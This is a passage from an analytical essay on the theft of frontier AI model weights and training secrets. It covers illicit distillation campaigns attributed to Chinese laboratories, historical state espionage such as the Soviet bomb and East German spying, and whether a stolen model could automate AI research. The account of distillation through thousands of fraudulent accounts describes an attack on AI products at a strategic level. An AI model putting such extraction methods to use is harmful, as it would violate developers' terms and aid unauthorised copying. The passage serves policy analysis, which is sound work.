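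It is uncertain whether anyone could keep this up. Banerjee suggested that a thief might have only "one chance", because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but added that more chances would not be surprising. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the American government to discover such a theft within a month. Dean also expected that raising protection from level 3 to level 5 on RAND's scale would take about a year, even as a top national priority. If those guesses are right, a thief who struck every six months could try twice more before the work was finished, though each attempt would be harder.

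Dean wrote the forecast as a supplement to AI 2027, a fictional account of the next few years in which China steals an American company's model once, in early 2027. A reader called it naive to assume China would manage only one theft. One of the scenario's authors agreed that a second theft was very plausible and said the choice had been a toss-up. They chose one mainly because the company and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower, and because China would by then be only two or three months behind, so it would gain little.

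Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had commented on the scenario before its release, replied that China would probably have stolen the full weights again. In the story, the company limits how much data can leave its data centres, so copying a file of about ten terabytes would take more than three months. Greenblatt had become less confident in such limits because developers were moving towards smaller models with more training on tasks, and because it might be possible to compress the files further.

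The value of a second theft depends largely on how long the copying takes. If copying takes three months and set-up takes one, d is four months. A country two or three months behind would then have better models of its own by the time the copy worked, so a second theft would be pointless. If copying takes only a few days, d falls to about one month, and the copy would be useful for one or two months. AI advances very quickly in the scenario, so even a month or two could matter a lot.

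### Algorithmic secrets

A thief who wants to build models, not just run them, also needs the leader's algorithmic secrets, meaning its unpublished training methods. These take up very little space. Dean imagined ranking a company's findings from the past month by usefulness and writing down the most important ones in ten kilobytes, or about four pages. Under Dean's definition, the defence has failed if more than one kilobyte of this, about a long paragraph, gets out.

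Dean estimated that stealing the secrets means moving about a million times less data out of the company than stealing the weights. The forecast's own figures, one kilobyte a month for the secrets and two terabytes for the weights, give a ratio of two billion. At either ratio, limits on outgoing data that slow the theft of weights don't protect the secrets. Dean thought around 1,000 employees at a leading American company could probably reproduce the secrets from memory. They can take this knowledge to a competitor by changing jobs.

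Dean guessed that 0.5% of these employees, or about five in 1,000, were leaking information to the other side. He based this on the rate of spies in the Manhattan Project. At least one alleged case is public. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

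Aschenbrenner put the value of the secrets very high. He argued in Situational Awareness that stealing them would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He started from an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2. A laboratory whose methods are m months out of date therefore needs more compute to get the same result, by a factor of

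10^(0.5 × m/12)

The factor is ten when m is 24, so the claim fits a thief whose methods are two years behind. Aschenbrenner did expect American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. If the followers' methods lag by about as much as their models did in 2026, the factor is only 1.5 for a lag of four months and 2.2 for a lag of eight. Even 2.2 is valuable to a laboratory that cannot buy enough chips.

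The lag in methods could be longer or shorter than the lag in models. A laboratory with few chips may have excellent methods and still produce weaker models, so the secrets would help it less. A laboratory that keeps up by training on the leader's outputs may be further behind in methods than in models. Aschenbrenner also thought that no amount of compute could replace some inventions, in which case their value can't be expressed as a multiple of compute. He expected developers to run short of training text, after which even a much larger cluster would not produce a better model without a new way of learning.

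Secrets lose value as rivals discover the same methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain how o1 was trained. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its method. Anyone who had stolen OpenAI's method in September would have gained about four months over people who waited for DeepSeek's paper.

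In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and public evidence is not enough to tell whether the leaks happened. Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier, as we would expect if they had the secrets, but they may have kept up through their own research or by training on American models' outputs.

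Banerjee assumed that an attacker able to steal the weights had probably stolen many of the leader's secrets too. Such a thief would be much better off than one with only the weights, because the secrets include methods meant for the leader's next model. The thief could use both to train a successor to the stolen model, and might come close to the leader's next model if it had enough chips. After that it would need new secrets, from spies or from its own research.

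### Distillation

A competitor can also get some of what it lacks through distillation, by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's. The technique is often legitimate. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil someone else's model in violation of the owner's terms.

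In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training examples. It said they also had Claude write practice tasks and, in DeepSeek's case, grade answers. A thief could use stolen weights in all the same ways, but these laboratories did not have the weights.

The largest allegations came later and concern Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, Anthropic alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). WDEZ reported that in September Anthropic gave a much higher figure for May to July, with a peak of nearly three million exchanges a day. The two periods overlap,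 so the figures cannot be added together.

| Company | When Anthropic made the allegation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | September 2026 | More than 151 million |

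Distillation has one advantage over a single theft of weights because the teacher keeps improving. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A thief with one stolen copy would have had to steal again to get the new model. Distillation can reach even Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one case of illicit distillation that involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

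A distiller is worse off than a thief in other respects. It can learn only from models that the leader lets customers use, and the leader can close the distiller's accounts. It also has to train its own model before it gets any benefit, while the thief already has a finished one.

The American government took up the companies' complaints on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that these six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. MeriTalk reported that the models included versions of Claude, OpenAI's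 GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a common practice that American firms also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the specific reports but attributed China's progress to its own scientific strength.

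Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper Global Times by the time it covered the June allegations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), the newspaper's article, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. These replies are mostly about whether distillation is acceptable and do not rebut Anthropic's specific claims about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has published a description of its evidence for those claims but not the underlying records.

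### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities distilled from American models. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the disclosures don't quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out. Anthropic also has a stake in this claim because it competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for chip export controls.

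The distillation campaigns collected billions of tokens of output, far too few to have replaced the first stage of training, which uses trillions of words. The outputs could matter much more later, when a model learns to write programs, use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic says the campaigns mainly targeted those skills.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how good the resulting models are. By Anthropic's count in February, DeepSeek had made about 1% as many as MiniMax, yet its V4 Pro was one of the strongest Chinese models that spring. So few answers from Claude can hardly explain most of V4 Pro's ability. DeepSeek may have learned from other American models too. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that OpenAI, in a February memo to a congressional committee, accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories'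 work. A few well-chosen exchanges might also have been unusually valuable, especially if DeepSeek used them for grading.

If distillation were the main reason followers stay close to the frontier, a large increase in it should bring them closer. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges for three laboratories in February and 151 million for Alibaba alone over three months of the summer, but the lag of open-weight models showed no clear trend in 2026. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting the campaigns, the frontier was moving faster, and models trained on the summer's answers may not have come out until the autumn. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at its November release would fit a larger effect, but it could have several other explanations.

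Distillation has therefore probably helped Chinese laboratories with particular skills, but nobody outside them has measured how much. Its effect would be clearer if American companies managed to stop it. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that companies relying on distillation were building on "fragile foundations", because developers would get better at detecting and preventing it. If he is right, those companies should fall further behind once they lose access.

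That would also make the leaders' weights more valuable to steal. The lags measured in 2026 already include whatever the followers gained from distillation. If a follower's best alternative lagged by nine months instead of six, a stolen model that took a month to set up would be useful for eight months rather than five.

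## What did earlier states gain by stealing technology?

In the long run, a way of making new models is worth more to a thief than any one model, and the same was true of older technology. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) mentions two monks who smuggled silkworm eggs from China into the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century. Smuggled cloth would have worn out, but the worms multiplied, and silk became one of the empire's most profitable goods. Few thefts are this simple, because a modern means of production includes factories, materials and trained people, which a spy can rarely send home.

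### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet agents obtained the design of the American atomic bomb and much of the science behind it. The most useful agent was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the weapon. The historian David Holloway described what Fuchs supplied in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Soviet scientists had no plutonium to examine, and Fuchs told them that its atoms often split on their own. A plutonium bomb therefore needed explosives all around the core to crush it very quickly. In June 1945 Fuchs sent a detailed description of the finished device. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the project, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

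The first Soviet bomb, a copy of the American plutonium bomb, exploded on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Without espionage, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, according to the best estimates in Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book. That would mean the spies saved two or three years. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, gives the consensus among historians as one to two years.

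The Soviet Union still had to find its own uranium. According to *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known supply. Gordin thinks the uranium shortage and the poor state of heavy industry delayed the bomb more than the physics did. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide that Soviet scientists found in a German town saved them a year on their first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

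If getting materials and building plants determined how long the Soviet bomb took, Soviet physicists might have had their own design ready soon after the plutonium, and the spies saved less time than the usual estimates suggest. But the intelligence also helped Kurchatov decide which plants to build, because he followed the Americans' route.

Mistrust of the stolen information also caused some delay. In October 1941 a Soviet agent passed on a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British project, noted in a 1995 review of Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books that the Soviet designers had to check everything Fuchs sent because they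 couldn't be sure it was reliable. The Soviet crash programme began in August 1945 and took four years, about as long as the American one, even though the Soviets had the stolen plans and knew that a bomb would work. Matching the American pace was still impressive for a country the war had devastated.

The Soviet Union did eventually close the gap in nuclear weapons for good, but it did so with its own mines, reactors and scientists, and the stolen design contributed little. The second bomb it tested, in September 1951, was nearly twice as powerful as the copy. Fuchs had also passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but these were misleading. Andrei Sakharov and other Soviet physicists worked out their own design, and in November 1955 they tested a weapon similar to one the Americans had tested three years earlier. Some of the time the spies saved on the atomic bomb may have carried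 over to the hydrogen bomb, which needs an atomic bomb to set it off. The Soviet stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one for most of the 1950s and caught up only after a large build-up in the 1960s and early 1970s.

### Copies of the IBM System/360

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. It hoped to save time and money, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a declassified assessment from the 1970s. *RYAD*, a post on the forum Scanalyst, notes that copying also gave access to a large library of Western software. Five Eastern European countries joined the project in 1969, according to another CIA report.

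The Soviet bloc had IBM's design to follow, but it still had to make the electronic components and mass-produce the machines itself. The CIA found the project at least three years behind schedule, with large-scale production still several years away. By then IBM had moved on to the System/370, which the Soviet bloc later copied too. Each copy took years to put into production, so the Soviet bloc could not catch up by copying again. Its factories built more than 15,000 of these computers over three decades, but they were always years behind IBM's current ones, according to *The Rise and Fall of the Soviet Computer Industry*, another Scanalyst post.

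Both posts blame the decision to copy IBM for holding back Soviet computing. Planners abandoned existing Soviet designs, and engineers who had been developing their own machines had to try to catch up with IBM's. The Soviet Union had built its own supercomputer, the BESM-6, as recently as the mid-1960s. But planners chose to copy IBM because they thought they were already far behind, and the poor components that delayed the copies would have held back Soviet designs too. So copying probably didn't cause the original gap, but it made Soviet computers very unlikely ever to overtake IBM's.

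The Soviet Union often had trouble using the technology it stole. Its acquisitions often led to "technical dead-ends rather than sustained progress", according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

### East German industrial espionage

The best measurements of what a state gained from theft come from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989, with a date, source and keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the items to 16 branches of industry. More than half of the items concerned computers and electronics.

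For each branch, they compared total factor productivity in the two Germanies. This measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. They then estimated an equation of this form:

change in the gap over the next three years = ρ × (stolen items in the past three years ÷ East German output) + other factors

The other factors included the size of the gap at the start, lasting differences between industries, and patent applications in each country as a rough measure of its own research. The study found a negative ρ, which means that more spying narrowed the gap. When the flow of stolen information was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, the gap narrowed by 6.9 percentage points more. The American think tank ITIF (2022) gives this figure as 7.3 in the study's final version.

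This could be misleading if the Stasi had concentrated its spies in industries where East Germany was about to catch up anyway. To check, the economists repeated the analysis using only the variation that came from informants already active in 1970, and again using the variation that came from productive informants ceasing to report. Both methods gave larger effects, though the differences could be due to chance. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information, and found no similar effect.

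Spying still didn't bring East Germany close to the West. The 2017 estimates imply that West German industry was more productive by these multiples:

| Industry | 1972 | 1989 | 1989, if East Germany had not spied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industry | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers and electronics | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

The final version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), reports a larger overall effect. Without spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. That would raise the last figure for all industry to about 3.3.

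East Germany stole more technology in computers and electronics than in any other field. It still fell further behind in that field, but it would have fallen much further without spying. In a 2017 *Science* article excerpted by OODA Loop, Meyersson said that espionage was "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

East Germany gained most from spying in industries where it was already fairly close to the West. The effect was three times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest gap as in the next quarter. Where the gap was largest, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Stolen research helps only people who know how to build on it, whereas a finished AI model is worth most to those furthest behind, because they only have to run it.

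Most of the benefit came from a small share of the information. The Stasi rated only 2.8% of the items it graded as "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect on productivity. Milan Quentel, who has since studied the spies with Glitz and another economist, said in the Hoover Institution's *Spies* (2024) that the top 5% of spies had supplied around 60 to 70% of the high-value information. A few good training methods, if leaked, could similarly be more useful to an AI laboratory than many ordinary documents.

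Spying also displaced some of East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. The 2017 estimates imply that this cancelled about a quarter of the productivity gain.

The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that East German industrial espionage ultimately failed, according to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017). She told Science that easy access to secrets had discouraged investment in research, and called the country's computing effort "a fiasco". Informants delivered the technology for a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, but East Germany still did not become competitive in chips. In *Out of Sight*, the historian Jonathan Zatlin blames the Stasi's practice of separating observation from the interpretation of what its spies saw. The figures for computing support Macrakis's verdict better than those for industry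 as a whole, where spying did narrow the gap slightly.

### The F-35 fighter

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, used the F-35 stealth fighter as an example in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He said the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone. Chinese hackers broke into less secure companies in the supply chain, used that access to get into others, and stole many of the plans and designs. Ladish said China then used them to build a copycat fighter.

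The aircraft usually called the copy is the FC-31, which China later developed into the J-35. The FC-31 first flew in 2012 with Russian engines, so the stolen files had not given China everything it needed. China also had to supply the factories, the test pilots and years of engineering work.

This case is weaker evidence than the others. Ladish did not compare how well the two aircraft perform, and we can't tell from a similar shape how much of the internal design came from stolen files. The gap has narrowed, since China now builds its own stealth fighters, but China also invested heavily in its aircraft industry over the same years. Nobody has separated the effects of theft and investment the way Glitz and Meyersson did for East Germany.

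### What theft costs the victim

Theft can also narrow a gap by slowing the leader. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, collected publicly disclosed cases of spying on American firms from 1995 to 2024. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by roughly 40% within five years, and the effects lasted up to a decade. Firms that spies targeted without success had no such fall, which suggests that the thefts caused the damage. The average theft may do less harm, though, if serious cases are more likely to become public.

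Glitz and Meyersson, by contrast, found no effect of East German espionage on West German productivity. They had expected this, because East and West German firms sold to largely separate markets. American and Chinese AI companies compete for customers, so a thief who sold access to a stolen model could reduce the income that pays for the leader's research. A thief who kept the model secret and used it only for research would not reduce that income.

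### Why an AI model may be different

Only one of the four gaps, the one in nuclear weapons, clearly closed for good. The Soviet Union built a complete nuclear industry of its own, and a bomb doesn't go out of date the way a computer does. IBM and the Western chip makers kept improving their products, so a stolen design was out of date by the time the thief could manufacture it. AI developers also keep improving their models, so on this evidence a stolen model should lose value much as a stolen computer design did.

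However, stealing an AI model avoids some of the difficulties that earlier thieves faced. Soviet engineers needed years to manufacture something like an IBM computer, but a copied model needs no manufacturing. The thief can also test the model by running it, whereas Soviet physicists had to check Fuchs's information for themselves.

The comparison fails more seriously if the model can do research. A blueprint can't correct its own errors or suggest a better design, an IBM computer could not invent its successor, and silkworms only produced more silk. Ladish pointed out in his talk that OpenAI's safety plan at the time relied on human-level AI to do safety research, and that such systems could also work on making AI more capable. Stealing a model like that would give the thief some of the skill needed to use other stolen information. East Germany lacked that skill in the industries where it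 was furthest behind. The theft might also add to the thief's own research instead of displacing it. But the thief would still have to find the chips, as the Soviet Union had to find uranium.

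## When can a stolen model do the work of the laboratory that made it?

If a stolen model can do research, the thief can use it to produce the code, data and methods that the weights file lacks. The thief runs many copies of the model. Some write training software, some build practice tasks with automatic scoring, and others design experiments, run them on small models and interpret the results. The thief then uses the changes that worked in a larger training run, which produces a better model. The new model takes over these jobs, does them better and builds its own successor.

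The thief needs the stolen file only for the first round of this loop. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that thieves could build stronger AI systems this way without first assembling a skilled human workforce. It adds that such a system could keep improving after the leak, whereas an ordinary stolen model stays as it was.

Laboratories have good reason to train models for this work, and much of it suits automatic training. Ryan Greenblatt described one suitable exercise in an August 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Podcast). A model gets eight chips and has to find a faster way to train a small language model about as capable as those of 2019. A computer can score the result, so a developer can set the exercise thousands of times with variations. Greenblatt added that partial success is easier to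 see than in mathematics. Someone trying to halve a training run's time can tell when they are halfway there, and most improvements still work when combined.

### The progress multiplier

Banerjee imagined GPT-8, an unreleased OpenAI model that would make research five times faster for both OpenAI and a thief. Banerjee thought this speed-up would make it "dramatically easier" for a country that was behind to leapfrog its rivals. If the thief's own programme had needed eight months to reach a given level of capability, it would now need 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 months.

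The fivefold figure is a progress multiplier, which compares a laboratory's speed with AI help to the speed the same laboratory would have without it:

multiplier = progress per month with AI help ÷ progress per month without it

Both halves of the comparison have to use the same people and chips. Otherwise the multiplier would also include the effect of extra staff or hardware.

A thief can have a higher multiplier than the leader and still be slower. Suppose the leader makes one unit of progress a month without the model and five with it. A thief with few good researchers might make 0.2 units a month without the same model and two with it. The model multiplies the thief's speed by ten and the leader's by five, but the thief's research still advances at only 40% of the leader's speed.

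Banerjee simplifies by assuming that the thief gets the same multiplier as OpenAI. The fivefold figure is for GPT-8 working with OpenAI's code, data, chips and staff. The same weights could speed up another laboratory's research by more or less than fivefold.

### Ten times the labour

Claims that AI will make research "ten times faster" are ambiguous, as Greenblatt has pointed out. They can mean that AI does as much research work as ten times the current staff would, or that software progress (the improvement in methods for training and running models) is ten times faster. Ten times the labour may produce much less than ten times the progress, because researchers spend part of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

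If waiting takes up a share w of a project's time, and AI makes everything else a times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/a)

| Share of time spent waiting (w) | Speed-up with ten times the labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 |

A laboratory that spends half its time waiting can never become more than twice as fast, however many AI researchers it has. The table also shows why the same model may help a thief less than it helps its developer. With ten times the labour, a developer that spends 10% of its time waiting becomes about five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, while a thief that has fewer chips and spends 30% of its time waiting becomes only 2.7 times as fast.

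The formula assumes that researchers still need the same experiments, but better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before starting, and learn more from small models. Greenblatt told Patel that the people trying to build reasoning models in 2022 would have gone faster if they could have tested each idea immediately and without bugs. He also said that a laboratory with plenty of compute can get away with mistakes because it can try many versions. So extra labour can replace some compute, but probably not all of it.

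Software is also only part of AI progress, because developers keep training models with more compute. Greenblatt estimated that someone who used today's methods with the compute that trained GPT-3 in 2020 would get a model somewhat better than GPT-4, or about as good as the best models of three years ago. By that estimate, software accounts for around half of the progress since GPT-3. If a laboratory spends half its time waiting, ten times the labour makes software progress 1.8 times as fast. Overall progress is then only 1.4 times as fast, if software is half of it and compute keeps growing as before.

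### How much AI speeds up research now

Most of the public measurements come from Anthropic. Its *When AI builds itself* gives internal figures up to the second quarter of 2026, and *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites a later one. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a figure OpenAI published in September. The only outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

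| Measure | Company and date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Anthropic, May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Code per engineer, compared with 2024 | Anthropic, spring 2026 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Researchers' estimates of their output, compared with having no AI | Anthropic, March 2026 | About 4 times as much | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic, August 2026 | Over 26%, up from under 1% in February | Patel |
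| Research output of AI agents for each day of human work | OpenAI, September 2026 | More than three days' worth | Kahn |
| Speed at which models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Anthropic, October 2026 | About twice as fast | METR |

The speed-up is smaller on measures closer to actual progress, which is consistent with Greenblatt's distinction. Engineers produce eight times as much code, researchers think they get four times as much done, and models improve about twice as fast. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and the fourfold figure is probably somewhat high. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

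For its own study, METR worked at Anthropic from August to October and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

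METR's figure compares Anthropic's pace with its own earlier pace, so it includes every cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8, and without that contribution the pace would have been 1.2. This implies a progress multiplier of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The true multiplier would be somewhat higher, because AI was already helping a little in the earlier period.

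Anthropic's own estimates are similar. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's description of the model's abilities and risks, and about 1.7 from the card for a smaller Claude Haiku model. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and METR calculated from that version's figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

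Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump when Mythos appeared. The acceleration becomes clear only when the data include models Anthropic was using internally.

OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. The heaviest 10% of users among those researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August, according to Patel. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents mainly help with technical work such as writing code and running experiments, and that researchers rarely use them for high-level planning. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves algorithms, including some used to train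 the models it runs on, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*.

Models now do very well on research tasks with a clear goal. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. The best models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always 15 months later. Anthropic also tests each new model on speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

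In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, and the compute cost about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, which is a serious weakness for a thief who wants to build a better frontier model.

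### Where the loop can break

Someone still has to decide what to work on. To see whether models can do this, Anthropic took 129 real research sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's choice was better than the person's. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, the results show that the models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

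Greenblatt thought in August that models could already match mediocre AI researchers, but that mediocre researchers aren't much help. *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's report on a discussion among three AI researchers, describes a similar doubt. One of them, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, distinguished research towards a measurable goal from research that has to find a new goal. His example of the second kind was the decision to train a model to predict what comes next in a large body of text, when others were trying to build intelligent systems by having them play games. Nobody knows whether AI can find new goals like that.

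Anthropic replies that such leaps are years apart and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A thief may also need less originality than the leader, because the leader's releases show which directions work. Everyone could see from OpenAI's o1 that long reasoning was worth pursuing, even though OpenAI kept the method secret. A thief with good researchers can also have them choose the direction and leave the rest to the model. The model's lack of judgement would be a bigger obstacle for a thief who hoped to replace researchers altogether.

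Data is another possible weak point. In the August debate, Patel argued that models had improved partly because companies had paid experts to turn their knowledge into examples and practice tasks. Greenblatt replied that laboratories spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, and that practice tasks have improved mainly because developers know better which ones to build and can use AI to build them. Patel compared data to oil, which is a small part of the economy but one it can't do without.

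Greenblatt's argument is stronger for programming and AI research than for law or politics, because a stolen model can create many programming and research tasks that a computer can check. The loop mainly needs models that are good at AI research, so a thief could start it without much data on other subjects. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought has also argued that data need not hold back automated AI research, because laboratories produce the relevant data when their own staff do research. That helps the leading laboratory more than the thief, because the weights file doesn't contain such data. Anthropic, for example, has records of how its researchers worked with Claude, including their mistakes, and a thief who took only the weights would not have them.

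Large experiments are a problem because a laboratory can run only a few. Greenblatt thought that models were most likely to fall short in AI research when making decisions about these experiments. A method can work on small models and fail on a large one, and a subtle bug can spoil a run that took months. He mentioned GPT-4.5, which OpenAI staff reportedly found disappointing. Laboratories can partly avoid the problem by training smaller models more often, and they can plant bugs to train AI to find them.

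The loop can also depend on the first laboratory's tools and staff. All of Anthropic's figures describe Claude working on Anthropic's code, for people who know that code well. Greenblatt estimated that a model can learn as much about an unfamiliar code base in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, but not as much as someone who has worked on it for two years. A thief with an established laboratory would have engineers to explain the code, while one without would need the model to write nearly everything. People also have to check the results, and Anthropic expects review to slow development if they can't keep up with Claude's output.

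Anthropic evidently thinks that details of how it does research would help its competitors. Before the study was published, it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, the aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that a thief with only the weights would still lack something valuable, though Anthropic has an interest in being cautious about what it publishes.

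### Part snapshot, part pipeline

A stolen model can be worth more than a snapshot even if it automates only part of research. Clymer and colleagues proposed that AI does most of a laboratory's software research if the laboratory would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by dismissing half its researchers and engineers. A laboratory could pass this test while people still made all the important decisions. A thief who stole its model would get a good part of the benefit of a research staff, but would still need some researchers.

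In the earlier example, a thief's own programme needs eight months to match the stolen model, and set-up takes one month. After set-up, seven months of work remain at the old pace. If partial automation multiplies that pace by m, the work would take 7/m months.

| Multiplier (m) | Months until the thief's own models match the copy, after set-up | Months ahead of the thief's old schedule by then |
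|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure snapshot) | 7 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

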